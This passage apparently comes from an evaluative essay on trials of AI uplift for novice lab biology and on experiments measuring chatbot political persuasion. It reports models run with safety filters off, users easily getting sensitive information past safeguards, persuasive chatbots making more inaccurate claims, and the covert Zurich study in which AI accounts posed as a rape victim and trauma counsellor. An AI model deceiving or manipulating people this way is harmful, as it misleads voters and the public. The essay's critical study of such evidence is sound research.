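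These studies satisfied neither camp. RAND's teams had used chatbots that sometimes refused to help, so the result might only show that the refusals worked. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that one of the gains OpenAI measured would have been statistically significant without a strict correction for multiple tests. People who thought the danger exaggerated could reply that writing a good plan doesn't show much about whether someone could carry it out, which is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about tacit knowledge. Both camps therefore had reason to want a laboratory trial, but before 2026 the only public ones were pilots with at most ten participants.

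### How the laboratory trial worked

Hong and colleagues ran their trial for Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions. They also had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two, a warm-up in measuring out tiny volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA, did not count towards the main result.

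Both groups could read websites and watch videos but could not ask anyone for help. The chatbot group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use chatbots before anyone knew who would get them.

An independent statistician assigned people to groups by a method that an auditor can check. The US standards agency publishes new random numbers at regular intervals. The team registered which future numbers it would use and published the program that turned them into group assignments. Since nobody could know the numbers beforehand, nobody could steer promising participants into one group.

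Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people judging their work did not. Participants gave their samples, under code names, to two couriers who had no part in the design or analysis, and staff tested samples from both groups mixed together. Most of the criteria for passing were laboratory measurements, such as the share of cells still alive, which leave little room for opinion.

Two philanthropic funders and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, paid for the study. They gave advice but had no authority over the design. However, a ten-member advisory board had to authorise publication, and two of the funders, including the Forum, each had a seat on it. The board's job was to judge whether publishing would be dangerous, and their two members could not outvote the other eight, but it would be better to keep funders out of that decision. The board also included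 Kathleen Vogel, a scholar known for arguing that tacit knowledge makes biological weapons hard to build, so the team could consult at least one prominent doubter on the design.

### What it found

The chatbot group did slightly worse on the main outcome and better on four of the five individual tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and chatbots | Ratio (95% interval) |
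|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Handling tiny volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The main ratio is fragile because only nine people finished. If two more members of the chatbot group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

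Intermediate results showed clearer signs that the chatbot helped. The chatbot group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the comparison group reached the step. The steps are not 22 separate pieces of evidence, however, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four.

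Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Between the second week and the eighth, the chatbot users became somewhat less confident in the chatbots, while the people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model treats a chatbot's effects on different tasks as related, so the plentiful data on growing cells also inform the estimate for rarer successes such as producing the virus. The estimate mentioned earlier, a 1.42-fold increase for a typical task, comes from this model, which also gives an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive.

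The 1.42-fold estimate for one task can't be cubed to show that chatbots nearly triple the chance of finishing three tasks. That calculation assumes that success at one task is unrelated to success at the next. In the internet group, 18.4% assembled the DNA and 11.8% produced the virus. If these successes were unrelated, about 2% of the group would have managed both, but 6.6% did. The same capable people tended to succeed across tasks, and some of them didn't need a chatbot. For the core tasks, the statistical model's estimate was a 1.32-fold increase, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

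### What a skeptic could attack

Hong and colleagues registered the primary outcome before the trial began, but registered the full analysis plan only after it had started. Although that would ordinarily be a serious weakness, the team finished the plan before learning who was in which group. When they switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers, they could see that few people were succeeding but not which group was ahead. The switch could not have changed the main conclusion, because both tests could detect only a benefit from chatbots, and the chatbot group did slightly worse.

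The team also changed some of the pass marks. The most important change came after the laboratory work had ended. The team cut the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original target because it had given participants too little material to reach that target. Because of the blinding, it could not have picked the new mark to favour one group. But the original mark might still have given a different result, since chatbots might help people produce a little virus but not a lot. The simplest remedy is to publish the results under both marks.

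Blinding does not make the pooled estimate more credible, because the team decided to pool the tasks after it knew the results. The team tried four versions of the statistical model and got broadly similar answers, so the estimate does not depend on one specification. A skeptic can still ask whether the team would have pooled the tasks if the main result had been positive. The next trial could avoid this question by including the pooled model in its plan.

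Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can also challenge the positive results. Among regular attenders, the result for growing cells was significant (p = 0.025), but this was one of four secondary outcomes, and a standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. Hong and colleagues did not apply a correction, reasoning that each task tests a separate skill. The test was also one-sided, so it counted only chance differences in the chatbots' favour. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value.

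The blinding depends on staff following the rules. The two groups worked in separate spaces, so a judge who found out which space a sample came from would also know its group. Researchers can easily check the blinding by asking the judges at the end to guess each participant's group and publishing how often they were right.

The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that blinding cannot correct. It was easier in some respects, because an attacker would have to find a laboratory and obtain the materials. It was harder in others, because an attacker could ask experts for help under a pretext, take longer than eight weeks and be more determined than a student paid by the hour. These differences apply to both groups, so they need not distort the comparison, but they mean that 5% is not an estimate of the share of would-be attackers who would succeed.

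### How many people it would take

The trial turned out to be too small because its designers expected far more people to finish. Based on pilot work, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. The forecasters described earlier were also too optimistic, though less so. The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

> n = k × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

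where p and q are the expected success rates in the two groups, and k depends on the risk of error the team will accept. Hong and colleagues wanted a 90% chance of detecting the effect with a one-sided test, which makes k about 8.6. The formula then gives 8.6 × (0.153 + 0.241) ÷ 0.216², or about 73 people, and a more exact version gives the 75 that they planned for.

If 6% of novices succeeded without chatbots and chatbots doubled this to 12%, the gap would shrink from 21.6 points to 6. Because the formula squares the gap, the number of people needed would grow 13-fold if nothing else changed. But rare outcomes vary less from person to person, which cancels more than half of that increase. The trial would therefore need about 385 people in each group, five times as many as it had. With the more usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a two-sided test (k = 7.85), it would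 still need about 350.

Putting 700 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work would be very expensive. Changing the measure would be cheaper. Researchers could choose core tasks that about half of novices can finish, or make progress through the steps the primary outcome. But reaching an early step is weaker evidence of danger than finishing, so both camps would have to agree beforehand how much each step counts.

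### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

The trial falls well short of showing that AI does not help novices in the laboratory. The interval for the primary outcome runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with chatbots to 6.9 points better. That is good evidence against the 21.6-point gain the designers assumed and the 15-point gain implied by the median forecasts. Measured as a ratio, though, the interval runs up to 2.62, so the trial does not rule out a doubling.

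These statements don't conflict, because a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% is both a doubling and a gain of less than 7 points. The result is somewhat reassuring about how likely a novice with a chatbot is to succeed, but much less so about how far chatbots multiply the existing risk. If the two sides had agreed in advance that 10 points was the smallest uplift that mattered, the trial would have shown that any uplift was too small to matter. It would have been inconclusive if they had chosen a doubling as the threshold instead.

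### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely on a computer. The study gave novices eight sets of problems, including questions about virology and laboratory methods and some programming. With chatbots, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that had expert scores, novices with chatbots beat experts without them.

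The figure of 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since the paper reports a roughly fourfold improvement on the test with the largest gain. If so, it would mean going from, say, 10% of answers correct to 32%. This is still a large effect, and the interval is well above 1.

A hostile reader would quickly find weaknesses in the study. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without chatbots, so those results depend heavily on who those ten people were. Another 47 people with programming experience did the longer computing tasks, usually one each. Some participants already had experience testing chatbots or writing prompts, which most novices lack. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. This weakens the claim that novices beat experts more than it weakens the comparison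 between novices with and without chatbots.

Chatbots working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On a written test, a novice can do well by copying the chatbot's answer, but in a laboratory the novice has to turn the answer into physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that cites both studies, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Refusals don't explain the difference, because the laboratory trial had the safety filters off and 89.6% of the participants in the computer study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

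Each camp can therefore accurately cite a result, either that chatbots made novices four times as accurate on a written test or that chatbots did not help novices finish laboratory work. Presenting either result as the answer to whether AI helps people make weapons is misleading. A trial that gave the same novices the written test and then the laboratory work could show how well gains on the test predict gains in the laboratory.

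### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The camps also disagree about why the chatbots did not help more in the lab. The popularity of YouTube fits the tacit-knowledge explanation, because videos show technique. But more than half of the group without chatbots learned to grow cells, a skill people usually learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be much harder.

The other explanation is that the advice was poor. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often got the DNA task wrong, and this was the one individual task where the chatbot group did worse. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a review of participants' conversations for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that the chatbots of 2025 had frequently given incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Newer models have therefore removed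 part of the main obstacle if it was bad advice, but not if it was lack of practice.

Mak had already taken a side in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. That is no reason to dismiss the analysis, but the other side would find it more convincing if someone like Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also helped score the advice without knowing which model gave it. More accurate advice also doesn't prove that a novice could use it.

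### Pilots and companies' own trials

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, none with laboratory experience, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If o1 made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference.

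Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not rely on significance tests at all, because people and laboratories vary too much. They would rather record in detail where people get stuck and how AI helps them get past it. Watching people closely did reveal things that a success rate would not have shown, such as an earlier version of the chatbot repeatedly telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. But a skeptic can't learn from such observations how large the uplift is, and will probably suspect that the researchers noticed what they expected to see.

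They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since otherwise there is little room for improvement. But such a task may be too hard even with AI. In the Active Site trial, hardly anyone finished the core tasks, with or without a chatbot. A pilot therefore needs to test both groups, not just the one without AI.

AI companies' trials are small and mostly test planning. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials in 2025 found notable uplift for novices planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. They note that earlier uplift studies had samples as small as eight to ten people. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans with Claude Mythos Preview than with the internet alone, scoring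 0.64 against 0.37, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

One of the newest trials, described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), shows how little a small trial can establish. Twenty people without science backgrounds had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, the company's new model, and ten used Kimi K3, an already available rival. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi. But 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

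Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices meaningful help. The trial had no group with only the internet, so it could not measure uplift directly. The many scores of zero suggest that most novices would not get far in five hours with either model. But a potential attacker might resemble the one person who scored 56, and we can't tell from the trial whether that person would have done as well without AI. The comparison is better suited to the company's question of whether releasing Beam would add to an existing danger than to the public's question of whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology.

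### Novices or experts

Some critics think trials of novices study the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so a model good enough to be dangerous will probably help them first. By the time a trial shows that novices can succeed, experts may have had dangerous help for a long time. Past cases give this view some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees working on biological weapons, and US investigators concluded that an army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

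Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a biological attack if they could. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, with an average of 0.2 among its 200,000 biologists with doctorates. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed. Experts may well have that large an advantage today, when a novice's chance is close to zero, but they would lose it if AI closed most of the gap.

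Luca Righetti, who was on the trial team and wrote about the trial for METR, accepts that it covered only one kind of threat and says researchers should start piloting studies of experts now. He expects these studies to be substantially harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer supervision because it could be misused.

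Experts differ from one another far more than novices do, which makes two small groups of them hard to compare. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Comparing each expert's two results means the study needs fewer people. But the tasks must be equally hard, and doing one must not teach skills that help with the other.

### Trials that arrive late

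Even a perfect trial may test models that people have stopped using by the time its results appear. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and the results appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after it began. In medical research too, the most rigorous evidence tends to be the most out of date. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, while the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review, tested one released three months earlier.

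As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a similarly sized laboratory trial with 2026 models. Active Site has committed to repeating its trial, and Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Until either publishes results, the best laboratory evidence on novices is about models more than a year old. The reanalysis of the conversations gives some reason to think newer models would help more, but it doesn't show how much more.

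Righetti concedes that nobody can run a trial for every release, because companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps every six months, each covering several models. Companies would keep using quick written tests for each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests. If the evidence had to be continuous, a laboratory could keep recruiting new participants and have them use each new model as it came out.

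He thinks the main obstacle is finding capable staff, since the first trial took four people more than a year. The $1.9 million cost is similar to that of developing the written tests. One leading biology test cost $2.9 million to develop and another about $0.4 million, according to METR. Such tests often become too easy for models within months, whereas a laboratory can reuse much of what it learned from its first trial.

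The proposal depends on companies being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. But once an open-weight model such as Beam or Kimi K3 is released, people will download copies that nobody can recall. Trial results that arrive six months after release are too late to inform the decision to release it, so the evidence has to come before release.

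## Measuring how far AI changes political views and actions

Persuasion experiments are much cheaper to run than laboratory work, because a conversation takes about ten minutes and participants can have it at home. Researchers have therefore run several very large ones since 2024, and the later experiments answer some of the objections to the earlier ones.

### "Nobody changes their mind about politics"

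Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, so skeptics have good reason to expect little effect from chatbots. Chatbots might change opinions of Donald Trump even less, because most Americans made up their minds about him years ago.

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election to exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful and factual, and it focused on a policy issue or personal quality that the participant had named as most important.

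On a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), participants moved two or three points towards the candidate their chatbot supported. Those points don't translate directly into vote share, since someone who moves from 100 to 98 will still vote for Trump. The team also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Harris gained 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and Trump gained 1.4 among people who talked to the pro-Trump one, according to the team's replies to the journal's referees.

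Testing both sides shows that the method works for both parties. It also rules out some mundane explanations, such as people drifting towards Harris because they answered the same question twice. That would have moved both groups towards her, but they moved in opposite directions.

The effects were larger in other contests. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs shifted opinion by more than ten points. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots won over roughly 10% of the people who had initially preferred someone else. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard most of what a chatbot could tell them about Trump. If so, results from his elections are a poor guide to how far AI could shift less familiar elections.

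The largest experiments so far covered policies instead of candidates. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the team compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, agreement rose by 9.4 points.

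Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the best model, instructions and training could shift views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. Picking the best of many combinations normally exaggerates the effect, because the top result is partly due to luck. The researchers avoided this by choosing the combinations with one part of the data and measuring their effect in another.

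The models persuaded people mainly through facts, or at least claims that sounded like facts. Telling a model to concentrate on information raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But the most persuasive settings were also less accurate. In fact-checking, 30% of their claims were rated inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

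It's unclear whether the false claims helped to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up evidence, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Conservatives will want to know who checked the facts. Another AI model, Perplexity, rated the claims, and the team compared its ratings with those of a politically balanced group of people. Perplexity marked one claim, that Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs showed his competence, as inaccurate because it relied on a biased selection of facts. That is a criticism of the argument, and a Trump supporter could reasonably deny that the claim contains a factual error. A safer method would be to have checkers from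 both parties rate the same claims and to count only the errors they agree on.

### What the referees demanded

*Nature* published the referees' reports on Lin and colleagues' paper along with the team's replies, so skeptics can see the objections and how the team answered them. The first draft covered only the United States. One referee objected that the team had tested few models, had written the chatbot's instructions with unusual care, and could show only that certain tactics were correlated with persuasion, not that they caused it.

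The team responded by running the Canadian and Polish experiments, in which it randomly varied the model and the instructions. It found no significant differences between models. In Poland, a chatbot told simply to persuade did about as well as one given the careful instructions, though the confidence interval allowed for it doing up to six points worse. Forbidding the chatbot to use facts made it significantly less persuasive in both countries.

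Another referee spotted a problem with that last result. The instructions had also forbidden the chatbot to use rationality or critical thinking, which the referee called "extremely lobotomizing". A chatbot told not to reason may persuade fewer people because it makes a bad conversation partner, whether or not it uses facts. The referee asked to see examples of the chatbot's messages, and was satisfied with the next version of the paper.

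The longest argument was about whether to correct for multiple statistical tests. The first referee asked for a correction, and the team replied that it didn't need one because it had named its main outcomes in advance. The referee pointed out that the supplement contained more than 40 models, some of which the team treated as firm evidence, and asked the team to label the exploratory ones. The referee accepted a later revision.

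One demand concerned the draft's warning of a "grave threat to democracy", which a referee thought didn't fit a chatbot that was polite and mostly accurate. The team replaced "threat" with "important role". Researchers who hope to convince skeptics should tone down such language before submitting, because a reader who sees alarm in the first paragraph will look for it in the analysis.

Vargiu and Nai, two referees who signed their reports, pointed out that the scale from Harris to Trump forces people to compare the candidates, so a score of 50 could mean liking both or disliking both. The team couldn't fix this because it had already finished collecting the data, which the referees called "an excellent argument in favor of registered reports".

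### "It will have worn off by election day"

About a third of the effect in the American experiment remained after a month, compared with between 36% and 42% in one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared chatbots with human persuaders. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the team asked participants about the same issues again, and 2,782 answered. Among these people, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The team had not preregistered the follow-up.

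The follow-up also addresses the objection that participants say what they think the researchers want to hear. Few people would keep up that pretence ten months later, so at least some of the change was real. The 11 points that disappeared may have been real changes of opinion that people later forgot or abandoned, or some of them may have been politeness from the start. An effect measured immediately after a conversation is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much people's opinions changed.

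For elections, timing matters as much as durability. If voting intentions fade as fast as the other answers did, a 2-point gain in early October would shrink to about 0.7 points by early November. A campaign could avoid most of that loss by holding its conversations in the last few days before the vote. Repeated conversations might also sustain the effect, but nobody has yet tested that properly.

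### "Ticking a box is not acting"

Lin and colleagues told participants the purpose of the experiment before election day to avoid influencing the election's outcome. That was the responsible choice, but it means the study has no evidence on how anyone voted.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured actions that researchers can ethically influence. Two preregistered experiments, with 14,779 British adults, used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. After a conversation lasting about seven minutes, people who wanted to sign had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

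In the first experiment, people who talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral. In the second, which tested eight strategies, the average difference was 19.7 points. The best strategy, which let the chatbot combine the other seven, produced a difference of 23.7 points. Chatbots also persuaded people to give more of a bonus payment to the organisation.

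The chatbots that changed people's opinions most were apparently not the best at getting them to act. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

These correlations rest on so few data points that they don't rule out a fairly strong relationship. With 15 combinations, the 95% interval around 0.05 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies, the interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

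In a more convincing direct comparison, instructions to give information about the issue were among the best of the eight at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did, which may explain the difference. Campaigners have long known that changing someone's mind and getting a sympathiser to act are different tasks.

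A study that measures only opinions could therefore miss AI's effect on turnout and misidentify the most dangerous chatbot. Signing a petition takes little effort, though, so a skeptic can fairly say that it reveals little about whether someone would switch parties when voting.

### "A good canvasser would do better"

Early comparisons between AI and people often used ordinary survey participants as the human persuaders. If the chatbot won, a skeptic could say that the humans were unskilled, unprepared or not trying. *AI out-persuades expert humans* addressed these objections one at a time in contests that ran from October 2025 to May 2026.

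The team recruited four groups: random members of the public, the top tenth of 1,154 people who had entered a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (including four world champions), and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters voted on which issues they could argue best, and everyone, including the AI, then argued those issues. The best performers in each group except the random members of the public could win up to £1,000.

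After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and find out what the AI would have said at any point.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About three hours of live practice | 5.6 |
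| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of issues, three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters | About eight more hours, with coaching | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters against a slowed-down AI | As above | 0.0 |

Each lead has a 95% interval of about 1.5 points either side. No individual persuader outperformed the AI by more than chance would explain.

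Giving the humans these advantages makes their loss much harder to dismiss. Each advantage could only have helped them, so the gap in ordinary conditions is probably at least as large. If the debaters had won after choosing the issues and spending weeks preparing, however, nobody could have said whether people are more persuasive than AI or had just had more help. A team should therefore give the advantages to the side it expects to lose.

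The tie in the last row shows that the AI's lead over the coached debaters depended on the length and speed of its replies. Normally it wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the team held the AI to a similar length and speed, its lead disappeared (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The team restricted length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

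Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can point out that at human speed the AI was no better than a very good debater, and that it needed 6.4 exchanges per conversation to match what the debaters achieved in 4.7. But a campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down, so people on the other side can reply that the tie explains the AI's advantage without reducing it.

The team also tested whether the canvassers or the AI could persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When participants received another bonus a few months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

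The experiment may still have understated how persuasive canvassers can be. Canvassers usually talk to people face to face, but here they had to type. They couldn't paste in prepared answers or begin writing until the other person had replied. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a text message from a friend may be more persuasive than one from a stranger. A future contest could let the canvassers choose the medium as well as the issues.

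### "Nobody would listen unless you paid them"

Felix Simon raised this objection, and it is the hardest to answer because every experiment described so far paid its participants. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, the typical conversation about an issue lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without being paid.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have studied the wrong quantity. A message's effect on the public depends on how many people see it as well as how much it moves each of them. If one message is twice as persuasive as another but reaches a hundredth as many people, it will have a fiftieth of the effect.

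The American effect was about 2 points, the same as in the earlier example, where a campaign had to reach one voter in ten to gain 0.2 points overall. The one-in-ten figure assumes the conversations happen just before the election. If they happen a month earlier and two-thirds of the effect fades, the campaign must reach three voters in ten for the same gain. An opposing campaign with its own chatbot could cancel much of that gain. The chatbots also moved opponents more than supporters, and opponents have the least reason to start a conversation, so campaigns would struggle to attract the voters they could sway most.

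Skeptics can add that AI has had little visible effect on elections, as Simon and Altay concluded about 2024. That is good evidence against chatbots swinging elections by several points, but little evidence against an effect as small as 0.2 points, because an election has no control group to show what the result would have been without AI.

People who worry about AI persuasion can reasonably reply that campaigns may not need to recruit anyone, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Whoever controls a popular chatbot could tilt its answers. But the chatbots in these experiments had instructions to persuade, which companies don't normally give them, and warning users that a chatbot is biased weakens its effect. The results therefore don't transfer directly to everyday use.

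Settling the question of reach takes a field experiment. Campaigns have reportedly begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans* cites a company's case study of a 2026 judicial election in Wisconsin, but a company's account of its own product won't convince skeptics. As of early December 2026, it is hard to find any published trial in which a real campaign randomly chose which voters its AI would contact.

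Such a trial would be fairly simple. A campaign already planning to send AI text messages would leave out a random part of its list. Researchers would then compare everyone it texted with everyone it left out, including people who ignored the message. Suppose that 5% reply and the conversation makes them 10 percentage points more likely to vote. The average effect on everyone texted, including those who didn't reply, is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points.

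The trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect a rise in turnout from 50% to 50.5%, by the formula in the section on biology. But text messages are cheap, and official records in the United States show who voted, so the researchers wouldn't need to pay or survey participants. Those records don't show *how* people voted. To learn that, the campaign could randomly choose whole voting districts and compare the published results.

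### The covert experiment on Reddit

The most realistic audience is one that doesn't know it is in an experiment. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another AI model first guessed the original poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

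Users of the forum can publicly credit a comment with changing their view. In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI earned this credit three to six times as often as human commenters. When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users were furious and Reddit threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team agreed not to publish.

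The experiment met Simon's objection because nobody had paid the users to listen. But it relied on deceiving people who had not agreed to take part, some of them about subjects as painful as sexual violence. Learning more about AI persuasion doesn't justify that deception, and the moderators already had a rule against undisclosed AI.

The study was also weaker evidence than its headline figure suggests. Human commenters chose which posts to answer, so they were not a randomly assigned comparison group. The false identities are another problem, because invented stories of personal suffering may have persuaded readers, and a human could have told them just as well. The team withdrew the paper, so skeptics have no finished study to examine.

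Researchers can get closer to real life while deceiving people less. They could recruit people for a year-long study of online messages and tell them that some messages will come from AI and try to persuade them, but not say when. Participants would know the risk and could leave at any time, but by the sixth month most would probably have stopped watching for the AI messages. In the field trial described above, the campaign would send its messages with or without researchers, so measuring their effect adds little harm. The messages should still say that they come from AI.

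A researcher who designs the messages has less freedom, because messages that change votes might change who wins a close election. Contacting equal numbers of people on behalf of each candidate reduces that risk, though the effects may not be exactly equal. Choosing a race that isn't close is safer still.

### "An advertisement works just as well"

Persuasive chatbots matter less if they only replace tools campaigns already have. The evidence on this conflicts. Chen, Kalla and others (2025) found that an older Claude model was not significantly more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le then tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and concluded that AI is now more persuasive than the ads (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

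Their clearest evidence concerns immigration. Participants watched an unrelated video, watched a pro-immigration video of 30 to 60 seconds, or talked to a chatbot that made the same case. The pro-immigration video raised the share who thought that illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

The comparison on the minimum wage is much less reliable. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from the 2025 experiment instead. They reduced that estimate from 9.7 points to 5.9 to adjust for differences between the two groups of participants. This adjustment accounts for about half of the 7.7-point gap between the advertisement's 5.9 points and the chatbots' 13.6 points. Without it, the gap would be 3.9 points, with an interval from about 0.5 to 7.3.

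A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models arguing both sides of each issue but left out advertisements. The evidence that AI persuades people more than advertising does therefore comes mainly from one issue, argued in one direction, with opinions measured immediately afterwards.

Other results conflict too. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the instruction to use information had no overall benefit, as it slightly helped three of the models but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

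Different models, issues and participants could explain all of this, and nobody can tell which matters while every team changes several at once. A joint study of chatbots and advertisements would need to fix at least these points:

| Choice | What Chen and colleagues did | What a joint study should do |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | One comparison on immigration and a borrowed estimate on the minimum wage | Test several for each side of each issue, chosen by people who make them |
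| Fair comparison | A video of up to a minute against a conversation of about seven turns | Compare equal viewing time, and separately compare equal cost |
| Outcome | Opinion straight afterwards | Opinion a month later, and an action such as signing a petition |
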